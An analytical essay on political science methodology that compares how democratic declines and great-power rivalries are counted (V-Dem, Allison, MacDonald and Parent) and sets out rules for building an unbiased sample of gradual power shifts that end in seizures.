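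In other breakdowns, power shifted over a long period with no obvious seizure. In Turkey, the Justice and Development Party won a majority in parliament in 2002. The country's score on V-Dem's index began to decline in 2007, and the government cracked down on mass protests in 2013. Maerz and colleagues treat the breakdown in 2014 as one part of a longer trend. Turkey had no period of a few weeks that decided the outcome, as Germany did in 1933.

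The 77 per cent is therefore the share of declines that ended in autocracy by any route, including foreign invasion. The rate of seizures after a gradual shift must be lower, unless every breakdown counts as a seizure.

### Coups within declines

Maerz and colleagues also compared the declines with two lists of coups that begin in 1946. More than a third of the declines that ended in breakdown included at least one coup. The coups typically came near the end of a decline and were not associated with its start. If the 77 per cent breakdown rate also holds for the years since 1946, more than a quarter of the declines with a known outcome included a coup and ended in breakdown. This is probably the closest the dataset comes to counting slow shifts completed by a sudden event.

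No democracy that survived its decline had a successful coup. Maerz and colleagues conclude that soldiers who step in to rescue a failing democracy almost never help and may contribute to its collapse. But their coding rule makes it almost certain that no surviving democracy will have had a successful coup. The dataset automatically records a breakdown when a democracy stops holding multiparty elections, and successful plotters usually suspend elections.

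Many coups also fail to fit the definition of a seizure, because the plotters were removing the party that had been gaining power, such as an elected government that was slowly taking control. Turkish officers did this in 1960 to a government that had become increasingly repressive since 1950, and a democracy followed. The case is not among the 96 because V-Dem rates Turkey in the 1950s as an autocracy, and its outcome was unusual. According to a January 2025 V-Dem policy brief, attempts to remove a leader who is gradually taking control are most likely to end in breakdown when they use irregular means.

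The coup data also leave out seizures of power by a country's own leader. Powell and Thyne, who compiled one of the two lists, count only attempts to unseat a sitting executive. In April 1992 Peru's elected president, Alberto Fujimori, closed Congress and suspended the constitution with the army's support. He was the side gaining power and took control by force, but this was not a coup under their definition.

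Batista (2024), in *Compared Autocratization*, studied 35 countries that went from democracy to electoral autocracy between 1990 and 2021 without a coup. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections that are not free and fair. In some of these countries, leaders distorted the contest in the months before the vote, and in others they manipulated it on polling day or afterwards. Stealing an election on the night of the count could qualify as a decisive event, but pressuring newspapers and judges for months is harder to describe that way, and leaders may have little power left to seize by the time of the vote.

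Slow declines have partly replaced sudden ones. Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2019), counted 75 episodes of substantial democratic decline since 1994. They attribute the slower pace to the greater consequences rulers now face for abolishing democracy abruptly. The political scientist Milan Svolik, who sorts breakdowns by who carried them out, finds that elected incumbents have ended more democracies than soldiers have since the end of the Cold War. If these findings are right, evidence from the coups of the 1960s and 1970s exaggerates how often a slow shift in a democracy now ends in a sudden seizure of power.

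War could also have ended a democracy. Since 1946, about 30 per cent of the declines that ended in breakdown included an armed conflict inside the country, compared with only two of the declines that democracy survived. The only war between states was India's with Pakistan in 1971, during a decline that Indian democracy survived. Maerz and colleagues do not report how many declines had both a coup and a civil conflict, so the shares for coups and civil conflicts can't be added together.

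### Nineteen survivals or nine

V-Dem's brief, which extends the count to 2023, lists 99 declines in democracies since 1900, of which 64 began in the last thirty years. The outcome is known for 49 of those 64, and democracy broke down in 41 of the 49, or 84 per cent. The brief reports that only nine democracies have survived a decline since 1900, eight of them since 1994. Maerz and colleagues had counted 19 survivors by 2019, and V-Dem does not explain the difference.

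Adding years of data cannot reduce the number of survivals from 19 to nine. Maerz and colleagues name three survivals from before 1994, in Finland (1937–40), India (1971–76) and Venezuela (1992). The brief's figures allow for at most one that early, so V-Dem must have dropped or reclassified at least two.

There are two likely reasons. V-Dem re-estimates its past scores every year, so a fall of 0.10 can become 0.09 and no longer be counted, or a country near the line can end up on the other side of it. V-Dem has also introduced a separate category for democracies that fall into autocracy and quickly recover. Some of the 19 had dipped briefly below the minimum standard, and V-Dem may now count them in that category.

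Three sources classify the United States differently. Maerz and colleagues list a decline there that began in 2015 and was unresolved in 2019. The brief names the country as a recent case of survival. *Unity makes strength* (Panzano and Tomini, 2026) also used V-Dem's scores, up to 2023, and found that the American index fell only from 0.91 to 0.85 under the first Trump administration, too little to qualify as a decline.

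The revision makes democratic decline look more dangerous. Fifteen of the brief's 99 declines seem to be unresolved, which leaves about 84 with a known outcome, the same number as before the revision. If democracy survived in nine of those, the breakdown rate would be near 90 per cent, although the brief cites a figure of roughly 80 per cent from an earlier study.

But the figure of 84 per cent since 1994 is probably too high, because breakdowns show up in the data sooner than survivals. Of the countries in decline in 2023, 28 were democracies when the decline began. Democracy had already broken down in 13 of them, and V-Dem's totals only add up if these 13 are among the 41 breakdowns. The other 15 were still democracies, so their outcomes are not yet known. The rate since 1994 will be 64 per cent if all 15 democracies survive and 88 per cent if none does.

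### Democracies that came back

A decisive event has to be hard to reverse, and many breakdowns were not hard to reverse. In the preprint *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) counted a decline as reversed if a recovery of at least 0.10 on the index followed within five years. They chose five years because most countries hold an election in that time, and they admit that the number is arbitrary. Of the 204 declines that finished between 1900 and 2022, 98 were reversed, or 48 per cent. Since the mid-1990s, 32 of 46 were reversed, about 70 per cent.

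The published version, *When autocratization is reversed* (2025), calls these reversals U-turns and adds data for 2023. It counts 102 U-turns, which make up 52 per cent of all declines and 73 per cent of those in the last thirty years. In 90 per cent of U-turns, democracy returned to roughly its old level or a better one. Nord gives 198 declines in total, fewer than the preprint's 204 even though the data cover another year, a further sign that V-Dem's revisions add and remove cases.

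These totals include autocracies that became harsher and then relented. In the preprint, 44 of the reversals began in democracies, and democracy had broken down in 39 of those before it recovered. V-Dem reports in its brief that democracy returned in a U-turn after 54 per cent of breakdowns in the last thirty years. If that rate is applied to the 41 breakdowns since 1994, democracy broke down and did not soon return in about 19 of 49 declines, or 39 per cent. Nord puts the share that ended in a stable autocracy at 35 per cent. This is perhaps the best estimate of how often a recent decline led to lasting autocracy, and it is less than half the headline rate.

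Most recoveries start early, on average about five years after the decline began. V-Dem has found no democracy that recovered its former level after declining for more than ten years, with the possible exception of Bolivia, whose recovery was still under way.

Unresolved cases also inflate the high share of U-turns among recent finished declines. A decline counts as finished as soon as the index rises sharply, but a decline into autocracy counts only after five years without a further fall. The preprint lists 40 declines still under way in 2022. If they all began since the mid-1990s, the 32 reversals are only 37 per cent of all declines in that period. Nord and colleagues suggest that about 28 of the 40 could turn around if the trend continues, but this probably overestimates the chance of reversal in the cases that have already gone on longest.

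Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, accept V-Dem's data but dispute the optimistic reading of it. They tested whether, after each U-turn that ended in democracy, the index went five years without falling by more than 0.05. They report that 82 per cent of the restored democracies passed before 1994 but only about 10 per cent (2 of 21) have since. Those two were Mali and Malawi, and both had ceased to be democracies by the sixth year.

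Their arithmetic is careless. Two out of 21 is 9.5 per cent, not the 10.5 they give, and no whole number out of the 19 earlier cases gives 81.8 per cent. They also note that five of the 21 recoveries ended in 2022, too late to judge. Without those, two of 16 lasted, so 88 per cent still failed and their conclusion stands. But their test is strict, because it counts a fall of 0.05 as failure. That is half of what V-Dem requires for a decline, and a restored democracy can lose that much and remain a democracy.

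Bianchi and colleagues explain the relapses partly by what the previous government left behind. In Poland the Law and Justice party lost power in 2023, but judges it had appointed and an allied president obstructed the new government's reforms, and a candidate it supported won the presidency in 2025. New leaders also inherit strong powers and have reasons to keep them. In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 on a promise to limit its powers, and three years later set off a constitutional crisis by dismissing his prime minister.

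In *Alarm or Caution*, Somer and McCoy (2026) studied 25 countries where elected governments had eroded democracy since 1990. They found that four had recovered their original quality of democracy, but that three of these (Guatemala, Poland and Czechia) had not yet held their gains for five years. A Carnegie Endowment study (2025) of Poland, Brazil, Zambia and Senegal describes attempts at recovery as relatively scarce and still new.

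Somer and McCoy's four recoveries in 25 countries and V-Dem's U-turn rate above half measure different things. V-Dem counts a country as restored once its score is within 0.10 of the old one, and its U-turns include military rule that ended in elections. Somer and McCoy require a full recovery and count only erosion under elected governments. Such erosion is the kind of decline most like a gradual power shift.

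### Declines that stopped early

The 0.10 threshold is the weakest point in the claim that nobody selected these cases by their endings. It excludes declines that opponents stopped at 0.06 or 0.09, and most of them would be negative cases.

Panzano and Tomini tested how much the threshold matters for declines in democracies since 2000. The standard threshold gave 52 declines, 25 of them without a breakdown. Lowering it to 0.05 gave 89 declines, 55 of them without a breakdown. Of the 37 added cases, 30 were survivals. In both tallies, a decline still under way in 2023 counts as a survival if democracy had not yet broken down.

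| Declines in democracies | Number | Share that broke down |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2019, known outcomes (Maerz and colleagues) | 84 | 77% |
| 1994–2023, known outcomes (V-Dem) | 49 | 84% |
| 1994–2023, including unresolved cases | 64 | 64% |
| Since 2000, fall of 0.10 or more, including unresolved cases (Panzano and Tomini) | 52 | 52% |
| Since 2000, fall of 0.05 or more, including unresolved cases (Panzano and Tomini) | 89 | 38% |

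A writer could take either a high or a low base rate from this table without misreporting any case. The lower figures will rise if some of the unresolved declines end in breakdown. But changing the threshold alone lowers the rate from 52 to 38 per cent, and even a threshold of 0.05 leaves out some well-known disputes. Israel's index fell from 0.76 to 0.72 between 2009 and 2023, too little to count under either threshold.

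Lowering the threshold further would eventually fill the list with noise, since a change of 0.02 may reflect only disagreement among experts. No threshold is clearly correct, and Panzano and Tomini call the choice more an empirical matter than a theoretical one. The right threshold also depends on the question. Someone who has just noticed the first signs of decline needs the share for small falls, because the decline may never reach 0.10, while someone whose country has already lost 0.10 can use the higher figures.

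The meaning of a decline also depends on the starting score. Bianchi and colleagues treat 0.5 as the threshold for democracy. A country that loses 0.10 from a score of 0.58 has almost certainly crossed that threshold, while one that loses 0.10 from 0.91 is still far above it. The same fall is therefore close to a breakdown by definition in a weak democracy but a warning in a strong one, so a single average describes neither very well.

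### What the survivors had in common

Researchers who include negative cases can ask why some declines stopped. Geddes had said that a study of collapses alone could not show this. In *Democracy in Trouble*, Williamson, Akor and Edgell (2024) paired five democracies that survived a decline led by their own government with similar cases to find out what had saved them. Drawing on this work, V-Dem wrote in its brief that aspiring autocrats in surviving democracies typically made serious errors, such as mismanaging the economy or tolerating corruption at the top, which made it easier for voters or legislators to remove them.

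Panzano and Tomini looked for combinations of resistance in 69 declines since 2000, using a method that tests which sets of conditions go together with an outcome. The most reliable combinations included resistance by courts or officials, non-violent protest, and either opposition parties or pressure from abroad. In Poland, judges resisted, people protested, European institutions applied pressure, and the opposition won the 2023 election.

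No condition was present in every surviving democracy studied, and some survived with little recorded resistance. These results need some caution because 43 of the 69 democracies count as surviving, including several whose declines were not over. When most cases end well, a common combination of conditions will often appear to work even if it has no effect.

### How dangerous a decline is

Part of the dispute over democratic backsliding comes from using different denominators. V-Dem's brief reports that 54 per cent of democracies have had no decline since 1994. If the 54 countries that did have one are the other 46 per cent, there were about 117 democracies in total. The 41 breakdowns therefore affected at most about 35 per cent of democracies over thirty years. So a decline that has reached 0.10 is very dangerous, but most democracies did not break down.

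Researchers who are less alarmed about democratic decline usually start from all democracies instead of the declining ones. Panzano and Tomini point out that declines have spread without a matching rise in breakdowns or in the number of autocracies, citing Jason Brownlee and Kenny Miao (2022) and Daniel Treisman (2023). Brownlee and Miao argue that wealth protects democracies, so erosion in a rich one is weak evidence that it will collapse. Treisman grants that the proportion of liberal democracies fell from 24 to 19 per cent after 2010, but says that the proportion of all democracies remained close to its record high. He finds the recent rate of failure unsurprising, given how many democracies are fairly poor.

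These arguments limit how widely V-Dem's average applies, but they don't contradict it. If poor and recent democracies are more likely both to decline and to break down, the 77 per cent figure mostly describes them. The calmer view has also become somewhat harder to defend since Treisman wrote. Nord reports 91 autocracies and 88 democracies, the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies have outnumbered democracies.

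Andrew Little and Anne Meng raised a more basic objection in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). V-Dem's scores depend heavily on the judgement of experts, who may have become gloomier as news about backsliding spread. Little and Meng used indicators that require less judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. They acknowledged that leaders may instead have learned to undermine democracy in ways that such indicators miss.

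The objection matters most for small, recent declines, where a slightly harsher expert could push a country past the 0.10 threshold. It matters much less for older cases in which soldiers closed a parliament or a government stopped holding elections, because experts had little to disagree about.

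## Rising and declining great powers, two lists that disagree

V-Dem's experts score every country every year, but nobody keeps a comparable record of power between states. Anyone who counts rivalries between great powers has to decide which ones to include, and the results of two well-known lists differ widely. Twelve of the sixteen shifts of power on one list ended in war, while on the other, war broke out close to the shift in one to four of eighteen cases.

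### Allison's sixteen rivalries

The political scientist Graham Allison popularised the phrase "Thucydides's Trap", named after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the rise of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta. Allison argues that whenever a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one, the strain makes war likely, and an ordinary dispute can set it off. He made the case about China and the United States in a 2015 article and in the book *Destined for War* (2017). He doesn't think war is inevitable.

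His evidence is the *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, a set of summaries from Harvard's Belfer Center, which he directed when the book came out. The four rivalries that did not lead to war are Portugal and Spain in the 1490s (the first case in the file), Britain and the United States around 1900, the United States and the Soviet Union, and Britain and France with Germany since the 1990s.

According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the researchers compiled the list by reading broad histories, such as Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, and noting every competition the historians described between a major rising power and a major ruling one. They compared these with specialist accounts of each case and used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements. They defined war as fighting that killed at least 1,000 people in a year. They used no numerical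 test for whether a power was rising or ruling, because no agreed measure of national power exists. They say the usual problems of selection bias do not arise because they were looking for every case since 1500, not a sample.

This defence works only if the sources record quiet rivalries as faithfully as violent ones, which is doubtful. The researchers relied partly on Jack Levy's *War in the Modern Great Power System*, a study of wars. They also report that six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 meet their criteria. Researchers can search a list of wars for rising powers in this way, but there is no similar list of rivalries that faded.

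### Critics and replies

Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, complains that Allison never says how large or how fast a shift must be, or whether economic or military strength counts, so the choice of cases seems arbitrary to him. Allison's list includes Germany's rise in Europe since the 1990s, although Germany, Britain and France were allies throughout, but omits the United States replacing France as the main outside power in Indochina.

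The Belfer Center has named fourteen more cases it might add. Hanania reports that only seven of them ended in war, which would bring the total to 19 wars in 30 cases, or 63 per cent. Among the cases since 1950, one in seven ended in war. He thinks nuclear weapons, greater wealth and better intelligence may have made older rivalries a poor guide.

A group of students and faculty at NYU tried to repeat the exercise with what they describe as the same method and literature. They found 21 cases instead of 16, then set aside three that they considered dynastic or religious quarrels. A difference of five cases between careful readers of the same books suggests that the selection rule leaves a great deal to judgement.

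Hanania argues that the way Allison chose rivals introduced selection bias. He compares it to finding the most aggressive people in a bar, counting how often they fight, and using the result to predict whether any two strong people will fight. A country that grew rich without challenging anyone would not be on the list. Allison could reasonably answer that he is asking how rivalries end, just as Skocpol asked only about agrarian states that had never been colonies. But then his 75 per cent figure applies only to powers that are already rivals, and it can't show that growth alone makes countries rivals.

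The evidence that the shifts caused the wars is also weak. *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020) discusses a book by the political scientist Steve Chan, who argues that power transitions are neither necessary nor sufficient for war. Levy, one of the contributors, agrees and notes that many great-power wars began without a transition, but adds that a transition could still make war much more likely. He also distinguishes a rising power that attacks to take what it thinks it deserves from a declining one that attacks before it gets weaker. Scholars have not settled which is more common, or whether war tends to come before or after one power overtakes the other. Another contributor, Tadeusz Kugler, says Allison's examples are almost the same as those in *The War Ledger*, a 1980 book by A.F.K. Organski and Jacek Kugler, but with less rigorous definitions and measurements.

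Allison answers some of this in an appendix called "Seven Straw Men". He replies "Agreed" to the complaint that sixteen cases are too few to support laws or to be of use to social scientists, and says that he wanted to explore a phenomenon, not to "create a data set for statisticians". Hanania points out that Allison had also written that, "judging by the historical record, war is more likely than not". Hanania is right that this is a statistical claim, so Allison can't decline to have it judged as one.

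Even at face value, the claim is weaker than it looks. Hanania concedes that, with sound methods, twelve wars in sixteen cases would make it more than 95 per cent certain that the true rate is above half. That holds only for a one-sided test. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 93 per cent, and it is valid only if the cases are independent. But the Hapsburgs appear in three of the sixteen cases, and the Second World War accounts for two of the twelve wars.

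### Choosing cases by economic rank

MacDonald and Parent (2011), in *Graceful Decline?*, selected cases of declining powers without regard to what happened next or whether anyone felt threatened. They counted a great power as declining if it dropped a place in the ranking of great powers by share of world economic output and stayed down for at least five years. They found eighteen such cases since 1870.

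*Resurrecting Retrenchment*, a Belfer Center policy brief by the same authors, summarises the results. The declining power cut back its commitments in eleven to fifteen of the eighteen cases (61 to 83 per cent), for example by relying more on allies or avoiding disputes. War broke out close to the change of rank in one to four cases (6 to 22 per cent). Over five years, declining powers increased military spending by 2.2 per cent, against 8.4 per cent for the others. Declining powers were also about a quarter less likely to start a dispute or be drawn into one.

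MacDonald and Parent also argue that cutting back works, because six of the fifteen powers that did so regained their old rank and none of the three others did. This is weak evidence, because if each of those three had the same 40 per cent chance of recovery, all three would still have failed more than one time in five.

In a later article, MacDonald and Parent (2024), in *The Dynamics of US Retrenchment in the Middle East*, list four conditions that favour cutting back:

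- capable allies can take over some of the burden;
- giving up one commitment does not endanger the others;
- defence is easier than attack;
- the power ranks low enough to fear losing its great-power status.

Declining powers with three or four of these always cut back, while those with two or fewer did so in 44 to 67 per cent of cases. Like the European empires, they conceded more often when it was less dangerous.

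The main objection to their rule is that economic rank is a crude measure of power. Kyle Haynes was among the first to criticise the paper, in the exchange *Decline and Retrenchment* (Thompson, Haynes and colleagues 2012). Their book *Twilight of the Titans* (2018) reduced the list to sixteen cases. Reviewing it in *Decline or Renewal?*, Zelikow (2019) noted that neither the United States nor China ever declines in their data, despite the famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward and America's troubles in the 1970s. The rule also misses Germany in 1914 because it had not lost its place in the ranking, though its leaders were deeply worried that Russia was overtaking them.

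MacDonald and Parent reply that output is at least objective, and that the alternatives do not apply equally well across countries and periods. Zelikow would rather list the occasions when a country's leaders had a great debate about decline. He expects that this list could have three times as many cases and still support MacDonald and Parent's conclusion, though he hasn't counted them.

Another gap probably makes the list look more peaceful than it should. Zelikow says that MacDonald and Parent treat China as a great power only from 1950. Nineteenth-century China had one of the largest economies in the world, lost ground to the industrial powers, and was repeatedly invaded. A power that falls far enough drops off the list, as the Hawaiian kingdom does from a list of today's states, and such powers are the most likely to have lost their position by force.

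### From British to American primacy

Both lists include Britain's loss of first place to the United States. Allison's list places it in the early twentieth century, while *Twilight of the Titans* has a case study of Great Britain in 1872, according to the bookseller Powell's. The American economy became larger than the British at about that time.

Under MacDonald and Parent's rule, we look at the years around 1872. In 1871 Britain agreed to arbitration over the damage that British-built Confederate warships had done to American shipping, and it paid $15.5 million after losing. It also cut back by withdrawing most of its troops from Canada, and no war followed.

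But Britain had lost very little of its primacy to the United States by then, because the Royal Navy was far stronger than the American one. The shift Allison describes came a generation later. In 1895 the United States intervened in a border dispute between Britain and Venezuela, and the fear of war caused a panic on the New York Stock Exchange. The prime minister, Lord Salisbury, told his finance minister in January 1896 that a war with America in the near future was "something more than a possibility". Britain accepted arbitration.

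According to the Belfer Center, the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister responsible for the navy, observed in 1901 that the Americans could afford to build a fleet as large as Britain's and then a larger one. The Admiralty quietly left the United States out of its rule that the Royal Navy should match the next two largest fleets combined. Britain gave way over the future Panama Canal, fishing rights and the Alaskan border. The historian Anne Orde judges that by the end of 1903 Britain had accepted American supremacy from Venezuela to Alaska and received nothing in return.

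None of these steps was a decisive event in the sense used here. Venezuela comes closest, but Britain made its main concessions by treaty, one at a time, over the following years. The shift was a negotiated transfer, or a series of them, and counts as peaceful under either method.

Britain stayed at peace with the United States because Germany was a nearer threat, Britain had no ally in the Americas against the United States, and the Americans were not trying to take over Britain itself. Salisbury regretted that Britain had not intervened in the American Civil War, when it could still have reduced its rival "to manageable proportions", and he thought the chance had gone. Both lists begin the case after that war, so neither includes the time when a preventive war was most feasible.

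The end date matters too. If the shift from Britain to the United States ended in 1903, it happened without a war. But Britain's lead in finance and at sea passed to the United States during two world wars, which left Britain exhausted and dependent on American loans. In 1956 American financial pressure forced Britain to withdraw its troops from Egypt. The world wars were decisive, but they settled Germany's challenge rather than America's. A gradual shift between two parties can therefore be peaceful and still depend on violence with a third.

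Britain's rivalry with Germany, its other rival, can be counted in different ways. *Twilight of the Titans* also has a case study of Great Britain in 1908, about when Germany's economy passed Britain's. Allison counts the rivalry as ending in war in 1914. MacDonald and Parent have to decide whether a war six years after 1908 was close enough to count, which may be one reason they give a range.

### Where the gap comes from

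Allison's list covers five centuries, while MacDonald and Parent's covers only the period since 1870. Eight of Allison's cases date from 1870 or later, and five of those ended in war. In three of the eight, the challenger (Japan twice, the Soviet Union once) did not overtake the larger economy it challenged, so it would not have caused a fall in rank. The other five cases include three wars, which began in 1870, 1914 and 1939.

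| Cases counted | Number | Ended in war |
|---|---|---|
| Allison's list, since 1500 | 16 | 12 (75%) |
| The same list with the fourteen cases under review | 30 | 19 (63%) |
| Allison's list, since 1870 | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| Those in which the rising economy overtook a rival's | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| MacDonald and Parent's list, since 1870 | 18 | 1 to 4 (6–22%) |

The last two rows have about the same number of wars but different numbers of shifts without war, so most of the gap comes from the denominator.

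Selection bias does not explain all of that gap. Half of the fourteen cases under review ended in war, compared with three-quarters of the original sixteen, so the first cases that came to mind were probably the more violent ones. But adding the fourteen to the original list lowers the rate of war by only 12 points, and the gap is more than 50 points. The bias may be larger than this suggests, since the same project proposed both sets.

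Most of the remaining disagreement probably comes from measuring different things. Defense One (2018) points out that MacDonald and Parent's cases include middling powers as well as dominant ones, and a fall from fourth place to fifth does not threaten the leading power. Of the countries they count as great powers, only Britain has lost first place since 1870, in 1872. MacDonald and Parent also look for war near the change of rank, while Allison counts any war in a rivalry that may last for decades.

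Like the counts of colonial wars, neither list records seizures. By the Belfer Center's accounts, the rising power came out ahead in about six of the twelve wars: the Hapsburgs against France, the Ottomans and Sweden against the Hapsburgs, Britain against France in the eighteenth century, Prussia against France, and Japan against China and Russia. England failed to displace the Dutch, and Napoleon's France, Russia in the Crimea, Germany (twice) and Japan in 1945 all lost. That makes about six seizures in sixteen cases, or 38 per cent. For MacDonald and Parent's cases, the share is at most 22 per cent in the years close to the change of rank, because the rising power may have lost some of the wars in those years or taken no part in them.

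## How to build a fair sample

Economic rank can be looked up without knowing whether a war followed, which is the great merit of MacDonald and Parent's rule. But none of the existing counts records seizures, so a researcher who wanted a base rate for them would have to build a new list, and should probably work in this order:

1. Name the two parties and state what counts as power between them.
2. Write a rule for when a shift begins that makes no use of how it ended.
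3. List every case that meets the rule in a stated place and period.
4. Drop the cases in which a seizure was impossible.
5. Code each ending by written criteria.
6. Mark the censored cases.
7. Record what the losing party kept.
8. Repeat the count with other reasonable definitions.

The order matters because anyone who knows how the cases ended can adjust the earlier choices to fit those endings. Publishing the rules before collecting any cases makes this harder.

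### From two parties to a list of shifts

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often armies that gained power relative to civilian governments ended up seizing control in South America from 1900 to 2000. The researcher could measure an army's power by its share of the state budget, the number of cabinet posts that officers held, or who appointed the senior commanders, provided that people recorded this at the time. A general reputation for influence would not work as a measure, because historians tend to credit an army with great influence if it later took over.

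A case could start when military officers' share of cabinet posts has risen by ten percentage points within five years. People at the time could have applied this rule without knowing the future, which is a good test of any starting rule. V-Dem's rule for democratic declines only partly passes, because nobody can know in the first year whether the total fall will reach 0.10. Starting the case when the fall reaches 0.10 would solve this.

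A five-year window would miss an army that gained one point a year for thirty years. A fifteen-year window would catch it, but would also let in more rises that meant little. The researcher can run the count with both.

The researcher then has the tedious job of checking every country in every year for shifts of power, including countries that no longer exist. This requires a rule for when one shift ends and the next begins. Otherwise a country with one shift lasting sixty years counts once, while a neighbour whose army gained and lost influence five times counts five times. The researcher also has to fix the area in advance, because the East India Company's rise looks gradual across India but sudden in Bengal.

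Even a complete search covers only what survives in the archives. In *Turning History into Data*, Cirone and Spirling point out that governments choose what to publish and elites choose which records to keep, so the surviving data are probably not a random sample. They warn that researchers may not realize this. In a study of power shifts, the missing cases are likely to be quiet ones, such as failed attempts to weaken a king, which may leave little trace because they don't produce a new constitution.

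### Deciding where a seizure was possible

Some shifts on the list could never have ended in a seizure, and including them makes seizures look rarer than they are among the shifts that could have. The best-known guide to removing them is Mahoney and Goertz's *The Possibility Principle* (2004). Millions of places and years have had no social revolution, and Skocpol did not use the United States in 1900 or Canada in 1890 to test her theory. Most people would agree that she was right to leave them out, but methodologists had no explicit rule to justify it. Mahoney and Goertz advise researchers to use cases where the outcome did not occur only if it was possible, and to set the others aside as uninformative.

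They turn this into two rules. The rule of inclusion makes a case relevant if at least one of the causes in the theory is present and favours the outcome. The rule of exclusion takes priority and makes a case irrelevant if it has any feature already known to prevent the outcome, even if several causes are present.

The causes of a seizure might be that the gaining party commands armed men, that soldiers or officials would obey it, and that a war or economic crisis has weakened its opponent. A shift with any one of these meets the rule of inclusion. The rule of exclusion might remove shifts in which the gaining party had no means of coercion and no ally with any. The researcher also has to choose when to judge each case, because whether a shift qualifies can change as it unfolds. The Bolsheviks had little prospect of taking power by force in March 1917, but by November they had the support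 of the Petrograd garrison.

Mahoney and Goertz wrote their principle for researchers who already have positive cases and need negative ones for comparison. Researchers counting how often something happens have to apply the same test to every case, however it ended. If they exclude only cases that ended without a seizure, on the grounds that a seizure was impossible, each exclusion raises the base rate of seizures.

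The principle is harder to apply when a cause varies by degree, because the analyst has to choose a level above which the outcome counts as possible. Mahoney and Goertz note that researchers often set this cutoff above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so that at least one cause is clearly present in every case, but that a lower cutoff is sometimes better. *Appendix F*, a note on method from a study of government intervention in company takeovers, describes an attempt to follow this advice. The researcher tried the median of each cause as the cutoff, then the average. Both removed only a negligible number of cases, probably because the study had already limited its cases by industry and size, and a higher cutoff might have removed relevant ones. The researcher finally drew four negative cases at random from those with the strongest causes.

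The same appendix gives the main objection to the principle, that the cutoff is subjective and always open to dispute. The choice can also be biased if the researcher knows how the cases ended. Quiet endings look inevitable afterwards, so a researcher who believes that gradual shifts are dangerous can sincerely conclude that a king who backed down could never have fought. If a list has 40 shifts and 8 seizures, removing ten quiet cases because a seizure seemed impossible raises the seizure rate from 20 to 27 per cent, and removing twenty raises it to 40.

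The set of relevant cases can also shrink in steps that all seem reasonable. *Analytic Induction for Social Research*, by the sociologist Charles Ragin, uses the example of mass protests against austerity measures that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) required of debtor countries. The protests are easy to list, but the countries where protest could have happened might be all poor countries, those with large debts, those that had recently negotiated over their debts, those under IMF conditions, or only those under severe ones. Each successive definition gives a smaller denominator and so a higher rate of protest.

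Ragin warns that irrelevant negative cases make a cause look stronger than it is, while according to the appendix they hide a real relationship. Both can happen. Suppose 8 of 20 countries with the cause had the outcome, as did 4 of 20 without it. Adding 60 irrelevant countries that lack the cause cuts the rate without it from 20 to 5 per cent, which makes the cause look much stronger. Adding 60 that have the cause instead cuts the rate with it from 40 to 10 per cent, which makes the cause seem to reduce the chance of the outcome. Only the second problem can arise in a count of gradual shifts, since every case has the supposed cause.

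Deciding which cases to exclude because a seizure was impossible always takes some judgement. To limit its effect, the researcher can base the exclusion rule on things people measured at the time, such as the number of armed men on each side, and report the rate both with and without the excluded cases. If any excluded case ended in a seizure, the rule was wrong about what was possible. Similarly, researchers on war often study only pairs of states that share a border or include a major power, because they consider other pairs very unlikely to fight. That rule would exclude Colombia and North Korea, although Colombia sent troops to fight North Korea in the 1950s.

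### Coding how each shift ended

The written criteria for a seizure should cover disputed cases. They might require that control changed hands within twelve months, that the gaining party used or openly threatened force at that time, and that the losing party's leaders had not agreed to the change. For 1688, a coder would then decide whether James II agreed to go, rather than whether the event was a "revolution". Two coders should work separately and report how often they disagreed.

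Researchers should also record what happened in the cases without a seizure. Ragin suggests asking of each negative case "What happened instead?", since cases that lack an outcome usually differ from one another. A gradual shift can end in an agreement, a stalemate, or a reversal by the losing side, as in Sweden in 1772. Researchers who want to know what keeps the peace need to distinguish these endings.

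Mikkelsen (2017), in *Negative Case Selection*, argues that quiet cases are worth studying even when no closely matching violent case exists, because they can show how a possible outcome failed to happen. He cites Skocpol's account of Japan, where the Meiji Restoration of 1868 brought a political crisis much like the one in France before 1789, but no social revolution. She argued that Japan had a bureaucratic state and no powerful landed upper class, so its reforms met neither the elite resistance nor the peasant rebellions that France's had. Quiet cases can also expose a faulty explanation, because a process that was equally at work in shifts that ended peacefully cannot be the whole cause of seizures.

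A fair sample also depends on which histories the coders read. Lustick (1996), in *History, Historiography, and Political Science*, describes a form of selection bias that can occur even with a perfect list of cases. Historians disagree about most periods, and their accounts reflect their own theories about what mattered. Social scientists tend to be more convinced by accounts that fit their expectations, and then treat the agreement as a test of their theory. Lustick recommends studying the disagreements among historians instead of treating any one account as the record of what happened.

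The English Civil War counts as a seizure after a gradual shift if the coder follows the older historians, but not if the coder follows Conrad Russell. The safest course is to code each such disputed case from two opposing accounts and report the base rate under both.

Coders should also record what the losing party kept, such as its lives, property, offices, or a say in later decisions. British monarchs kept a throne, while the last Inca rulers kept nothing. A scale based on these records would also measure how bad a loss of control was. Coding only whether a seizure happened leaves this out, since the losing party lost more in some negotiated transfers than in some seizures.

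### Choosing cases for close study

A scale is also better for finding causes. Plümper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019), in *Case selection and causal inferences in qualitative comparative research*, used computer simulations to test eleven rules for choosing two cases to compare. In the simulated data, an outcome depended on a cause, one other factor and chance, and the true effect of the cause was 1. In each of 1,000 samples, they picked a pair of cases by each rule and estimated the effect from that pair. The table gives the average error for seven of the rules, with extra weight on large errors.

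| How the two cases were chosen | Error, choosing from 20 cases | Error, choosing from 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cause differs most, other factor differs least | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Cause differs most | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Cause and outcome differ most, other factor differs least | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Cause and outcome differ most | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Other factor differs least | 23.4 | 6.9 |
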